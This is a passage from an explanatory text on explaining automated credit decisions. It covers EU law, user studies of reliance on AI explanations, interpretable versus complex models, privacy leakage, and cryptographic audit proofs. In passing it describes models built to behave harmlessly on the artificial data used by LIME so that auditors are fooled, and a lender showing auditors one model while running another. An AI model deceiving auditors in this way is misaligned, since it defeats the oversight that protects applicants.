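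An expert appointed in Vienna thought that the company should disclose its mathematical formula and the value it had assigned to her for each factor. The expert thought it should also provide a list of scores it had calculated with the same rule over a year, so that she could check the information. The Court of Justice held instead that a company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company cannot refuse on the grounds that its model is too complicated.

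The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the woman to what extent different data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. The invented lender could probably comply by telling the applicant that it would have approved her with one fewer missed payment, whereas a table of Shapley values might be too hard for her to understand. But the court did not specify which counterfactual to choose, so the lender might also comply with a letter that mentioned only her income.

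Article 15 gives her some protection against a badly chosen reason, because it separately entitles her to see her personal data and check that they are correct. If the lender's file included the stray phone bill, she could find it there even if the explanation never mentioned it.

The words "actually applied" also make faithfulness a legal requirement. If the Viennese court confirms that the score Dun & Bradstreet gave the woman differed from the rating behind the refusal, the company has to explain why. She may still be unable to check the explanation herself. If a company believes the necessary information includes trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person assessed may see. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025),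 notes that the Court interprets EU law and leaves the dispute to the national court.

The right under the GDPR covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so a bank might avoid it by having an employee make the final decision with the model's estimate on the screen. The Court of Justice narrowed this gap in 2023, when it ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that calculating a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score.

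Article 86 of the AI Act will go further once it applies. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from most kinds of high-risk AI system, including credit scoring, even if a person makes the final decision. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person affected considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can demand "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where EU law does not already provide this right, so it mainly adds protection when a human is involved in the decision.

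For the refused applicant, the main elements would presumably include the unpaid account, and the bank would also have to explain how much its employee relied on the model's estimate. The bank has this duty because it uses the system, even if it bought the model from another company. In that case, it can give a faithful explanation only if it obtained enough information about the model, or enough access to it, at the time of purchase.

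## Usability: whether people can act on what they are given

Even a faithful explanation is of little use to the applicant if she cannot find the relevant entry or does not know where to dispute it. In experiments with thousands of participants, researchers have tested how well people use the information AI systems give them. Several results contradict the common assumption that seeing more of a model helps people catch more of its mistakes.

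### What usability means

The international standard ISO 9241-11 defines usability as the effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction with which specified users achieve specified goals in a specified context of use. Effectiveness is how accurately and completely people achieve their goals. Efficiency is how much time, effort and money this takes them. Satisfaction is how well the experience meets their needs and expectations.

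Under this definition, usability depends on who is using something and in what setting. A refusal letter may work well for a lawyer at a desk and badly for an applicant reading it on her phone. A letter can also meet two of the three elements and fail the third. One that takes ten seconds to read and leaves the applicant feeling fairly treated is efficient and satisfying, but it is ineffective if she never discovers the stray phone bill.

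In the loan case, three different things can be usable or unusable, and each has its own users.

| Object | Users | Goal | A measure of effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI system | The bank's loan staff | Decide applications correctly | How often staff accept the model's correct estimates and overrule its wrong ones |
| Its explanations | Refused applicants | Learn the reason and correct any error | The share of wrong entries that applicants find and dispute |
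| The ethics framework | Developers and assessors | Find problems before launch | The number of serious faults they find by using it |

ISO/IEC 25059, a 2023 standard on the quality of AI systems, treats transparency as part of usability, along with user controllability, which is whether a user can intervene appropriately and in time. VDE SPEC 90012 does almost the reverse and places part of usability under transparency. The ISO arrangement makes sense for the bank's staff, because information about the model helps them only if they can act on it. Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, similarly argues that workers who oversee AI need to see which actions are open to them and get feedback on how well they are doing. The ISO arrangement makes less sense for error rates that the bank sends to a regulator, who never uses the system.

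### Seeing inside a model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people who can see how a model works are better at noticing its errors. In four preregistered experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model that used either two inputs or eight. Some participants saw the model's weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, while others saw only its predictions. With one exception, the predictions were the same for everyone, so only the presentation differed.

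People who saw the weights of the two-input model were the best at guessing its predictions. But on ordinary apartments, they followed those predictions no more closely than people who used the eight-input model without seeing its weights. Following their model would have made both groups more accurate.

The study also included a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, which the model badly overpriced because its weight on bathrooms was so high. The weights shown on the screen revealed this flaw, yet people who could see them corrected the price less than people who could not. The reported test statistics imply a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, and about 0.35 in the second, which had 750. These effects are small to moderate, but in the opposite direction from what most people would expect.

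Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected information overload, with people too occupied with the model's weights to notice the odd apartment. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth, it disappeared only for people who saw a message pointing out the unusual combination of rooms. The fourth experiment is better evidence for overload, because the third also changed which earlier estimate people had in front of them when they made their final one.

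All the participants were laypeople using one simple model. A credit analyst who works with the same model every day might understand its weights at a glance. But an analyst at the bank could make a similar mistake, studying the table of weights and not noticing that the phone bill lists an address where the applicant has never lived.

### Explanations and agreement

Many early studies found that people made better decisions when an AI system explained its advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that the AI in these studies was more accurate on its own than people were, with or without its help. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would therefore have improved their decisions.

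Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation.

On the beer reviews, people were right 82 percent of the time on their own, 89 percent with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88 percent when the software also highlighted the words that had most influenced the answer. Adding explanations brought no significant gain on any of the three tasks. Humans had written the explanations for the law questions, so poor software does not account for this result.

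On the beer reviews and the law questions, explanations that supported only the AI's answer made people more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the two effects largely cancelled out. On the book reviews, they improved accuracy by 5 percent when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could easily spot its mistakes there.

One possible remedy is to make people think before they accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI misidentified that ingredient a quarter of the time. The ordinary designs showed its suggestion and explanation immediately, while the other three made people request the suggestion, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds.

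When the AI was wrong, people accepted the ingredient it suggested 64 percent of the time with the ordinary designs and 48 percent with the designs that made them think (d = 0.36). Correct choices rose from 8 to 27 percent, but people without the AI got 49 percent of the same questions right. Across all questions, including those where the AI was right, people chose correctly about equally often with the two kinds of design (56 and 57 percent).

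Buçinca and colleagues describe a trade-off between how effective a design is and how much people like it, but the evidence for it is mixed. People rated the three thinking designs as more complex, at 2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale. They were also slightly less keen to use them, at 3.62 against 3.78, but that difference could be due to chance. The evidence is clearer that people who liked and trusted a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. A bank that chose its software based on staff preference could therefore end up with the version that helps staff catch the fewest errors.

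### Explanations from language models

These experiments used highlighted words, tables of numbers and short justifications, whereas language models write fluent paragraphs. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions with two possible answers, along with a language model's answer to each. Half of the model's answers were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to sources, and some with both. The explanations gave supporting facts and did not necessarily describe how the model had reached its answer.

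| What people saw | Agreed when the model was right | Agreed when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

As in Bansal and colleagues' experiment, explanations made people agree more with the AI whether it was right or wrong. Sources worked better, since they increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. Half the answers were wrong, so the table implies that people's overall accuracy was 44.5 percent with the answer alone, 47.7 percent with an explanation and 52.6 percent with sources. Explanations improved accuracy slightly, even though they led people to accept more of the AI's errors. Overall accuracy was low because the researchers chose questions that most people had got wrong in a pilot study.

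Explanations also made people less inclined to ask questions. When the model was wrong, 65 percent of people who saw only its answer said they would ask a follow-up question, compared with 28 percent of those who also saw an explanation. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. For example, one wrong answer stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. But only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained such contradictions.

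*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that people who felt they could rely on an AI system used its explanations somewhat more often (a correlation of 0.26), while people who used the underlying evidence tended to rely on the system less. These are correlations, and people who already distrust a system may be more likely to look for evidence. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a neuroradiology study in which detailed, fluent explanations from GPT-4 led people to defer to it even when its recommendations were wrong. Current models make fewer mistakes than the ones in these studies, but users still have to notice the remaining ones.

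*The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2024), a meta-analysis combining the results of many experiments, found that people performed better with AI support that included explanations, but that the explanations were not the main cause. A later meta-analysis of the same question, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), covers 4,589 participants and, according to its abstract, compares AI support that includes explanations with unaided decisions. Any gain in that comparison could come from the AI's advice alone, so it would not show that the explanations helped.

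Recent studies therefore largely confirm the earlier pattern, but many researchers do not measure reliance, which matters most here. The table of measures in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists 29 references for trust, meaning people's view of how competent a system is, and only two for reliance. A hospital could learn from such research that doctors trust a system more when its output is explained, but not whether they follow it when it is wrong.

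### Easy to accept and easy to check

Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI under some conditions. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they would gain by getting it right. If checking the explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many people will accept the answer without checking it.

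In five studies, 731 people had to find the exit of a maze with help from an AI that was right 80 percent of the time. The AI's explanation was a highlighted path to the exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could see the mistake.

On small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to overreliance. On the largest, 50 by 50 squares, it reduced overreliance because following the path was much less work than solving the maze. Written directions such as "left, left, up" described the same path but did not help. When the software turned the path blue after it crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw that version. People also overrelied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

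An explanation can be easy to use because it is easy to accept or because it is easy to check. A smooth, short and confident paragraph is easy to accept and may leave the reader feeling that there is nothing left to check, whereas a highlighted path is easy to check. This would explain why sources worked better than explanations in Kim and colleagues' experiment, since a link gives people an easy way to test an answer, although they clicked on one only about a quarter of the time. This is an inference, because none of these experiments varied smoothness, length and confidence separately.

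Mazes also differ from loans because everything needed to check the path is on the screen, whereas a bank employee cannot tell from the file whether the applicant will repay or whether the phone bill is really hers. A line naming the bill therefore makes checking easy for the applicant but not for the employee.

Explanations may also help people learn when to leave a task to an AI, even if they do not help them spot a particular mistake. In two experiments with experts, *Knowing (Not) to Know* found that explaining an AI's general logic helped people judge their own ability at a task, and that they then delegated to the AI more often and more effectively. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes giving supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low. It hypothesizes that this would stop people from rejecting good advice without making them accept as much bad advice.

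### Labels and frameworks for developers

People who build and buy AI systems also have to choose between short summaries and full documents. Under VDE SPEC 90012, for example, an assessor works through dozens of questions, while a buyer may see only the label.

For *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people, most of them software developers, engineers or researchers, about such labels. The interviewees saw prototypes that resembled the EU's energy labels and showed ratings of two image-recognition models for accuracy, speed, energy use and robustness.

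Many interviewees liked the labels because they were quick to read, and the researchers counted more than 50 remarks about how labels could help with decisions. But interviewees also wanted more detail, and 19 remarks explicitly concerned the risk that simplification would confuse people or prevent deeper understanding. One interviewee thought "robustness" meant that the model rarely hallucinated, when it meant resistance to deliberately altered images. Others could not tell how the separate ratings produced the overall grade. One interviewee praised the label because, once you know it, "you don't even have to read" the other reports. That is convenient, but it means fewer people will notice if the label is wrong.

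Fischer and colleagues suggest labels that users can adjust to their own priorities and that link to more detailed documents. The links seem clearly useful, but adjustable weights are riskier because a supplier could choose weights that favor its own model, and buyers could no longer compare two labels directly.

The study is limited because the researchers recruited people through their own networks and social media, and showed them labels that members of the team had helped develop. They asked people what they thought of the labels but did not test whether the labels helped them choose better models. The labels also left out values such as accountability, so the study provides only indirect evidence about ethics frameworks. A more direct test would give several teams the same faulty loan model, have some use the full VDE scheme and others a one-page checklist, and count the faults each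 team finds.

### One line or ten pages

The bank has the same choice with its refusal letter, illustrated here by two invented versions. The short one gives a single reason, "You have an unpaid account on your credit record." The long one is a ten-page notice with the model's weights, its error rates and every entry in the applicant's file. The unpaid phone bill is on page seven, with the name of the company that reported it.

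The applicant can read the short letter in seconds and may well believe it if she has ever paid a bill late, but it gives her nothing to check. The notice contains everything she needs, though she might give up before page seven or overlook the bill among the numbers, as people overlooked the three bathrooms.

In *How Much Information?* (2016), Kizilcec studied 103 learners in an online course. Other learners graded their essays, and software adjusted the grades for harsh or lenient graders. One group saw only the final grade, a second also read a short description of the adjustment, and a third also saw the original grades and how the software had changed them.

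Among learners who got a lower grade than they expected, average trust on a scale from 0 to 6 was 3.02 with the grade alone, 3.72 with the short description and 2.77 with the full details. These learners trusted the system about one standard deviation less than those who got roughly the grade they expected, except in the group given the short description, where there was no such gap. Each group had only 30 to 39 members, so the exact figures are uncertain.

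Kizilcec concludes that designers should provide neither too little information nor too much. That is reasonable advice for maintaining trust, but trusting the bank more does not help an applicant it wrongly refused. The short description assured learners that the software had corrected for bias, a claim they could not check. The full version showed them the numbers, and some of those who then lost trust may have had good reason. If the bank chose whichever letter kept trust highest, it might choose the one that discouraged justified complaints.

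A better letter would make the important entry easy to check. It could start with "Unpaid phone bill, 180 euros, reported in March", followed by the phone company's name, a question about whether the bill is hers and a link to the correction form. A second link could lead to the ten-page notice.

The bank could test all three versions of the letter on volunteers by planting an error in each person's invented credit file. It would count how many people found and reported the error, time how long they took, and ask how satisfied they were. Satisfaction ratings alone would not be enough, since people who missed the error might still be happy with the letter.

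## Where the criteria conflict with one another and with accuracy, privacy and security

To write a better refusal letter, the bank has to reveal part of how it decides, keep records detailed enough to answer complaints, and perhaps give up a model that nobody can explain. Some of these trade-offs are unavoidable, while others come from poor tools or from two people using the same word to mean different things. It helps to know which are unavoidable before deciding what to sacrifice.

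### Why values conflict

Victor and Bélisle-Pipon's *Medical AI, Categories of Value Conflict, and Conflict Bypasses* reviewed 115 studies of medical AI and found 44 conflicts between values. The most discussed conflict, between accuracy and transparency, came up in 16 papers.

Conflicts over values can arise within one person or between people. One person may want two things that a device cannot fully provide together, as when someone with dementia wants a navigation aid to allow both freedom and safety. Different people may also want different things. For example, radiologists may want to inspect a model's reasoning, while patients mainly want the right diagnosis. People may also define the same value differently, as when some take health to mean the absence of disease and others the ability to pursue their main goals in life.

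Designers also need to know what causes a conflict, because the remedy depends on it. The bank examples here are invented.

| Cause | Example at the bank | What might ease it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical limits | The most accurate model is too complex for anyone to follow | A better simple model |
| Limited money or attention | The same two analysts write the documentation and investigate complaints | More staff or shorter documents |
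| People want different things | Applicants want to know the exact rule, and the bank wants to hide it from competitors | Different disclosures for different people |
| One word with several meanings | The bank says it is transparent because it documented its model, but the applicant wants to see her own file | Saying which meaning applies |

Victor and Bélisle-Pipon illustrate the conflict between accuracy and transparency with a model that reads medical scans, and suggest that making it produce a saliency map could lead to more wrong diagnoses. The main danger is that an unfaithful map would mislead the doctor, rather than that the model would become less accurate, because most saliency methods run after the model has made its prediction and leave that prediction unchanged. A hospital would not reduce this danger by choosing a different balance between accuracy and transparency.

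*Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Douglas and Lu, 2023) catalogues ten interactions among accuracy, robustness, fairness, privacy, explainability and transparency. Robustness here means a system keeps working in unfamiliar conditions or under attack. Four of the ten interactions involve accuracy, paired in turn with robustness, fairness, privacy and explainability.

Some of these interactions are helpful. Developers can reuse the documentation they need for explanations in public disclosures, which can expose unfairness and create pressure to fix it. Others depend on the circumstances. Training a model to resist attacks tends to make it more accurate when training data is scarce and less accurate when it is plentiful. Differential privacy, which adds random noise to protect individuals' data, usually reduces overall accuracy only slightly but can reduce it much more for under-represented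 groups.

The catalogue gives the direction of effects but not their size, so a design team can use it to identify a conflict but not to judge whether the conflict is worth worrying about. Its six properties also exclude two of the four criteria, accountability and usability. Sanderson and colleagues left out accountability because it is hard to quantify and closely tied to transparency.

In the loan case, the criteria mostly help one another. If a clear, usable letter leads the applicant to correct her record, explainability and usability have made the decision more accurate, although a test of the model on the bank's stored data would not show the improvement.

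### Does an interpretable model have to be less accurate?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, disputes the common assumption that a model simple enough to follow must be less accurate. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Rudin considers the "Rashomon set", the set of all models that are nearly as accurate as the best one. If this set is large and varied, some of its models probably resemble simpler functions, so the set is likely to include a simple model.

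Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, explains why the set is often large. Many outcomes are noisy, meaning the inputs do not fully determine them. Two borrowers with identical files may have different outcomes because one later loses her job. A complex model tends to learn such accidents from its training data and then does worse on new cases. Analysts therefore restrict themselves to simpler models, a larger share of which perform about equally well. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) describes this sequence, and *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) lists loan decisions among the noisy problems to which it applies.

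An accurate simple model is likely under this argument but not guaranteed, because simple functions have to be able to approximate the good complex ones. Finding the model can also take a lot of computing. Rudin counts curves and carefully optimised decision trees as simple, so a bank that tries only a straight-line formula has not tested the claim.

The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is one model that fits Rudin's idea. It learns a curve for each input, plus some joint effects for pairs of inputs, and adds up the results. A loan officer could use the curve for missed payments to see how much two missed payments lower the score.

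Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, found that an explainable boosting machine (EBM) was almost as accurate as the best of the ten models they tested. They trained the models to identify people who had had a heart attack, using answers from 442,067 respondents to a US health survey. They measured how often a model ranks a random person who had a heart attack above a random person who did not, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best model scored 0.8440, CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, 0.8439, the EBM 0.8430, and plain logistic regression 0.8405.

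The choice of data mattered much more than the choice of model. When Bin Tareaf and colleagues removed two facts that doctors usually learn only after diagnosing heart disease, every model's score fell by about 0.05, more than ten times the difference between the best and worst models.

The newest general comparison is less favourable to simple models. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 99 methods on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 tabular datasets. Several of the top methods are tabular foundation models, which are large networks trained in advance on many other tables that then predict from examples in a new one.

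| Method | Elo rating | How much lower the best method's error was, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model, tuned | 949 | 34.6% |
| EBM, tuned | 1,220 | 21.2% |
| XGBoost (many decision trees), tuned | 1,336 | 18.1% |
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,957 | 4.4% |

Elo ratings reflect how often one method beats another. The ratings here imply that XGBoost beats the EBM in about two comparisons in three, and that Kumo-Tabular beats it in nearly 99 in 100. The last column shows how large the wins are, which Elo ratings do not measure. Switching from the EBM to XGBoost would usually gain little, while switching to the best foundation models would gain considerably more.

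The two results are compatible. The foundation models in the heart study, TabICL and TabPFN v2, have ratings of only 1,303 and 1,246 on TabArena, so the study did not test the EBM against the strongest current competitors. TabArena averages over many kinds of data, while Rudin's claim is about noisy problems. It is no longer safe to assume that choosing an interpretable model involves no loss of accuracy on tabular data in general, but the loss may still be very small for loans. The bank can find out by training both kinds of model on its own records.

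Developers are also trying to make the complex models easier to inspect. *XNNTab* (2025) describes an interpretable neural network that matched XGBoost on some datasets and fell slightly short on others. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, changed the last step of a foundation model so that each prediction is a weighted average of known outcomes. The modified model performed as well as existing foundation models on 55 datasets. A bank could use it to see which past borrowers counted most towards a refusal. However, the network that measures how similar borrowers are remains opaque, and the bank could not show the applicant those borrowers' files without violating the borrowers' privacy.

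The conflict is much harder to deny for images and language. Rudin accepts that very complex networks dominate both fields and attributes this to the lack of noise, since a picture of a chair always contains a chair. In 1998, Yann LeCun and colleagues reported that a linear classifier misread 12 percent of handwritten digits, while a neural network misread less than 1 percent.

Some image networks are partly interpretable and lose little accuracy. In 2019 Chaofan Chen, Rudin and colleagues built one that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of its training photographs. It was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary versions of the same networks. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) cites networks of this kind as evidence that interpretable models can be equally accurate even for images. But a person can see that the network matched two beaks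 without knowing why it rated them as similar. For language, people can follow a program that counts positive and negative words in a review, but nobody has built a model that simple that can write the bank's refusal letter.

### What explanations give away

A company that explains its model's decisions also reveals something about the model. Suppose a lender's scorecard multiplies each of 100 inputs by a weight and adds a constant. A competitor who could see exact scores would need to submit 101 invented applications to work out the whole scorecard. If the lender also disclosed every input's weight as an explanation, one application would be enough.

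The effect is also large for neural networks. In 2018 Smitha Milli and colleagues studied explanations that show how sensitive a model's output is to each input. Using these explanations, they could reconstruct models with orders of magnitude fewer queries than they would have needed with predictions alone. A refusal letter that names two entries reveals far less, and the bank can limit how many applications one person submits. The risk is greatest when a company offers detailed numerical explanations through an automated service.

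Explanations can also leak information about the people in the training data. In a membership inference attack, someone tries to work out whether a particular person's record was in that data. Learning that it was could itself harm the person if, for example, the data covered only people who had gone bankrupt. In 2021 Reza Shokri, Martin Strobel and Yair Zick showed that explanations calculated from a model's gradients can leak a significant amount of this information, because they reveal how the model behaves close to a person's record. The amount varied considerably between datasets. Explanations that show actual past cases disclose those records directly.

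Attackers may also benefit from ordinary technical documentation. Sanderson and colleagues warn that details of a model's design and training data can help people identify individuals or craft inputs that make the system malfunction. They also report the opposite view, familiar from software security, that secrecy is a weak defence. As a compromise, they suggest giving trusted parties more access than the public. This works well in the loan case because the applicant has little use for the model's weights. It would work less well for independent researchers if the company decided whom to trust.

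### Gaming and genuine improvement

Publishing a decision rule lets people change their behaviour to satisfy it. Suppose a bank lends to anyone with at least 5,000 euros in savings on the day they apply. Among 1,000 such borrowers, 4 percent fail to repay. The bank publishes the rule, and 200 more people qualify by borrowing money from relatives for a day. If 15 percent of these 200 fail to repay, the overall rate rises to (40 + 30)/1,200, or about 5.8 percent. The rule is now a less accurate guide to who will repay, and it favours people with wealthy relatives.

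Now suppose the 200 people save steadily for a year instead, and the habit makes them as reliable as the others. The rate stays at 4 percent, and the bank has gained 200 good customers. People responded to the published rule in both cases, but they became more likely to repay only in this one. A change is an improvement if it affects the outcome the bank cares about, and gaming if it affects only the measurement.

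Telling real improvement from gaming requires knowledge of causes, as John Miller, Smitha Milli and Moritz Hardt argued in 2020. Past data may show that savers repay loans more often, but not whether saving makes people reliable or reliable people tend to save. A bank that doesn't know which is true can't tell in advance whether publishing its lending rule will do harm.

Organisations have an interest in exaggerating the danger of gaming. The legal scholars Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg argued in 2019 that gaming is possible in fewer situations than companies and governments suggest. People must be able to change the measure easily, and it must be only loosely connected to what the organisation wants to know. Even then, the change may not lead to a wrong decision. Missed payments are hard to game because nobody can undo them, and the best way to avoid new ones is to pay on time.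 A score based on how often someone charges their phone would be much easier to game.

An organisation can also choose a rule that is harder to game. In a field experiment in Kenya, Daniel Björkegren, Joshua Blumenstock and Samsun Knight offered people rewards that depended on how they used their phones. When people knew the rules, those that accounted for how hard each behaviour was to change outperformed standard machine learning. Using such a rule may mean giving up some inputs that predict well only while they are secret.

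None of this justifies hiding the phone bill from the applicant. She cannot manipulate the system by pointing out that the debt is someone else's, and correcting her file makes the bank's estimate more accurate.

### Conflicts among the four criteria

More disclosure can make information harder to use, because readers' attention is limited. In 2008 Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor estimated that an American internet user would need more than 200 hours a year to read the privacy policies of the websites they visited. Nobody could read them all, even though each might be reasonable alone. The bank's ten-page notice has the same problem on a smaller scale. The better letter removes most of the conflict by only linking to the notice. But someone still has to decide what goes first, and a bank could use that choice to make an awkward reason hard to find.

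Audit logs support accountability but can threaten privacy. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) uses them as an example of a measure that helps with one requirement and creates risks for another. The same conflict came up when Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues (2021) interviewed 21 scientists and engineers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, for *AI Ethics Principles in Practice*. One interviewee said that finding out who was accountable for a failure might require sensitive information that the people involved would not share.

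The ombudsman can find the phone bill only if the bank's log includes the applicant's credit record as it stood on the day of the refusal. If the bank receives 50,000 applications a year, after a year it will hold copies of 50,000 people's credit records, which staff could misuse and thieves could steal. If it deletes the copies after a month and the applicant complains in the fourth month, the evidence will be gone. The bank can reduce the conflict by deleting the records once the deadline for complaints has passed and opening them only for an investigation. It cannot remove the conflict entirely, because the ombudsman needs the same details that make the log sensitive.

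An explanation that satisfies an applicant may also be useless to an auditor. "You have an unpaid account" is short and plausible, but to repeat the calculation and check other cases, an auditor would need to know which method chose that reason, which borrower the method compared the applicant with and which version of the model it examined. Most applicants would find these details confusing, so the bank needs to keep a second, fuller explanation that matches the one in the letter.

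*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) points out that a bank has an incentive to give an explanation that nobody can contest, because an applicant could use a more revealing one to prove discrimination in court. The bank may also have several explanations to choose from, since two equally accurate models can make similar predictions while giving different importance to the same inputs (*Can we Agree?*, 2023). Rudin treats the existence of many good models as an opportunity to find a simple one, and it also lets a bank look for one with convenient explanations. An auditor could ask to see the models the bank rejected, but an applicant would not know that they existed.

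Disclosure can also shift the work of checking onto the people least able to do it. One way to test explanations is to collect many decisions with their explanations and look for contradictions, such as a bank treating the same debts differently in its letters to two applicants. Yadav and colleagues object that this puts the whole burden on customers, who usually have only one decision each. A bank could publish everything needed for the check and then blame applicants for not doing it.

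The work of checking should be divided according to what each party knows. An applicant can reasonably be asked to check her own record, but she cannot test whether the model treats thousands of people consistently. An auditor or regulator should do that, and the bank should pay for it.

### Proving a check without showing the model

Better tools reduce some conflicts between openness and secrecy. Victor and Bélisle-Pipon point out that people sometimes want transparency only as a means to another goal, such as accountability, which a designer may be able to achieve in another way. Kroll and colleagues proposed one such way, zero-knowledge proofs, and later researchers have built and timed systems that use them to check AI models.

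Yadav and colleagues apply the idea to explanations. In the loan case, their system would work like this:

1. The bank publishes a cryptographic commitment to its model. It also fixes the settings of the explanation method, a version of LIME.
2. The applicant's software sends a random number. Combined with a secret number the bank has already committed to, it determines which altered copies of the applicant's data the method uses, so the bank cannot select convenient ones.
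3. The bank returns the decision, the explanation and a proof that the method produced this explanation from the committed model.
4. The applicant's software checks the proof without seeing the model's weights.

In tests on three standard datasets, with small neural networks and ordinary LIME, producing a proof took at most 1.5 minutes on a large server, and checking it took 0.12 seconds. The applicant would not have to collect other people's letters, and the bank could keep its model secret from her.

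The proof shows that the bank ran the method correctly, but not that the explanation is faithful. Slack and colleagues' deceptive models, which behave harmlessly on artificial data, exploit a weakness in LIME. If a bank built such behaviour into the model it committed to, the proof could still be valid. The system also doesn't stop decisions and explanations from leaking information, so a competitor could still try to copy the model from them.

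Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, use similar proofs for audits. In their example, a lender proves to an auditor that its approved model produced certain credit risk scores. It does so without handing over the model, which could contain trade secrets and traces of customers' data.

In a test with a small neural network trained on German credit data, an ordinary prediction took 6.7 microseconds and a proof took 0.74 seconds, about 110,000 times as long. Checking the proof took about 0.15 seconds. At that speed, a bank with 10,000 applications could prove every result in about two hours on the same computer. The extra time would matter much more for a service that makes millions of predictions an hour, or for a large language model.

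Two faster options offer weaker guarantees. Proving only one prediction in a hundred reduced the average time to about 8 milliseconds but left the other 99 without a proof. In earlier studies of image models, prediction on secure hardware, which isolates a computation from the rest of the machine, took only about 1.05 to 2.13 times as long as ordinary prediction. However, the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that nobody has found a flaw in the chip.

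Scaramuzza and colleagues acknowledge that cryptography alone does not stop a lender from showing the auditor one model and using another on customers, because their proof covers only the model the lender committed to. They compare this with Volkswagen, whose cars ran differently during emissions tests than on the road. To rule it out, the auditor would also need evidence from the running system, such as a tamper-proof record linking each customer's result to the approved model. That record is another detailed log, so the lender would again have to protect the privacy of the people in it.

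## How conflicts between the criteria are decided

A cryptographic proof can ease the conflict between openness and secrecy, but someone still has to decide whether the bank should spend its budget on fuller explanations or an easier appeal form. In their catalogue of conflicts, Sanderson and colleagues warned that developers may make such choices haphazardly, by letting one principle override the others. More careful methods exist, but they can lead to different designs even when people agree on all the facts.

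### What kind of conflict it is

*The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics* (Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues, 2019) argues that principles are of little practical use until people identify the tensions between them and work out how to resolve them. Nearly everyone can agree that AI should serve "the benefit of humanity" because agreeing commits them to very little.

More specific principles can be too strict. In 2018 a UK House of Lords committee declared it unacceptable to deploy any AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system can fully explain its decisions. Whittlestone and colleagues object that the committee ignored cases such as a life-saving diagnostic system that all its users would accept without a full explanation.

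A conflict between criteria can be a strict trade-off or a practical tension. In a strict trade-off, nobody can get more of one value without losing some of another, so people have to decide which matters more. A practical tension exists only because current tools or knowledge fall short. A bank facing a practical tension can launch its system now and accept less of one value, or wait and pay for research. While it waits, the people the system would have helped go without it.

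Some conflicts disappear when people define the criteria precisely. *Ethical guidelines for the use of artificial intelligence and value conflict challenges* (Petersen, 2021) gives the example of software that predicts whether an offender will reoffend. Its maker keeps the inputs secret, so courts seem to face a choice between an accurate tool and a transparent one. If transparency does not require showing every input to everyone, there may be no conflict.

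Petersen considers three ways to decide the conflicts that remain. One is to rank the values. Another is to reduce them all to a single value, as utilitarians do when they judge every option by its effect on well-being. Petersen objects that people would still disagree about what well-being is and whether, say, publishing a model increases it. These disagreements are about definitions and facts, so they don't refute utilitarianism, but a bank's managers would argue about them for just as long as they would about the original values.

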